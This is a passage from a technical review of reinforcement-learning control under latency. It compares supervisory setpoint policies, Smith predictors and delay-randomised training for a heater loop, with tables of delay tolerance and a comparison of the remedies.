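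*Robust nonlinear set-point control with reinforcement learning* adds a network's output to that of a fixed, untuned PI controller, mainly so that training explores useful water levels early on. The network still moves the pump directly, so its latency remains in the loop.

#### How slow a supervisor must be

A policy that writes setpoints acts like a model predictive controller, which usually supplies setpoints to lower-level PID loops (Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025, journal version). Such a supervisor is less sensitive to latency because it reacts slowly. A loop that reacts ten times more slowly has a crossover frequency ten times lower, so it can tolerate roughly ten times as much delay.

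Suppose a supervisory policy measures a product property that follows the heater's temperature, and moves the temperature setpoint at a rate equal to the error, expressed in °C, divided by an adjustment time. The heater's PI loop, which has 13 seconds of dead time, then moves the temperature toward that setpoint. Solving the equations for the combined loop gives the latency at which the policy starts to oscillate.

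| Adjustment time (s) | Latency tolerated (s) |
|---|---|
| 260 | 382 |
| 104 | 137 |
| 52 | 56 |
| 26 | 15 |
| 16 | 0 |

With an adjustment time of 260 seconds, the policy could tolerate data arriving six minutes late, but at 16 seconds the two loops oscillate against each other even if the data arrive instantly. The period of this oscillation is 110 seconds, close to the PI loop's own period of 106 seconds. The policy raises the setpoint because the property is low while the PI loop is still catching up with the previous increase, and both push in the same direction.

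The policy's control interval uses part of this allowance. Writing a new setpoint once a minute adds an average delay of 30 seconds, which would leave about 26 of the 56 seconds in the middle row. Halving the gain of the PI loop, as Lawrence and colleagues did with their flow loop, reduces the 56 seconds to 47.

A supervisor can also fail when the lower loop stops following its setpoint. If an operator switches the PI block to manual or the valve reaches its limit, a policy that adds increments to the previous setpoint keeps adding them, and the temperature overshoots once the loop starts following again. The DCS should therefore send the policy the loop's status and hold the setpoint until normal control resumes.

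Supervision makes the learned controller act more slowly. Supervision suits a policy meant to find an economical setpoint, like the one that ran two buildings' cooling plants at 5-minute intervals. It is no use if the learned controller was meant to improve on the fast loop itself.

### Choosing between the remedies

| Remedy | What it must know about the delay | If that knowledge is wrong | Main cost |
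|---|---|---|---|
| Smith predictor | One value, and a process model | Safe in a linear, stable loop for errors below λ; may oscillate beyond that | Fitting and maintaining the model |
| Delay-aware model-based learning | Exact number of steps | Plans for the wrong state; correct the queue, keep the model | Data for the model, and a search at every step |
| Belief-based offline learning | A fixed value or a maximum | Estimates the state at the wrong time | Large data set; retraining if the delay exceeds the maximum |
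| Learned PID gains | Little, if gains change slowly | Old gains remain in use longer | Keeps the limits of PID control |
| Learned setpoints | A rough upper limit | Little effect until latency nears the supervisor's margin | Slow response |
| Delay-randomised training | A range | No assurance outside the range | Long training, and weaker control at the usual delay |

Predictors improve control when the delay is known precisely. Suppose routing signals outside the DCS adds a steady 6.7 seconds to the heater loop's delay, for a total of 19.7 seconds. A PI controller retuned for that delay accumulates an error of 67 °C·seconds after a 1% disturbance. A Smith predictor with λ = 10 seconds accumulates 50 °C·seconds, and the bound guarantees stability as long as the predictor's assumed delay is within 10 seconds of the true value. If the latency varied by 30 seconds from hour to hour, that guarantee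 would no longer hold, and randomised training or a slow supervisor would be the better choice.

Time stamps make a predictor more useful on an irregular network, because it can look up the age of each measurement and simulate ahead by exactly that amount. Buffering also gives the predictor a known delay, but with older data. Neither method detects a change in the process's own dead time.

A predictor can also be combined with randomised training. The predictor compensates for the measured delay, and the policy is trained with the predictor in place while the simulator's true delay varies randomly around the predictor's value. Training then includes the oscillations that a wrong delay causes, which encourages the policy to keep its gain moderate. The randomised range only has to cover a few seconds of uncertainty instead of the whole delay. None of these studies tested this combination or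 compared a predictor with randomised training on the same process.
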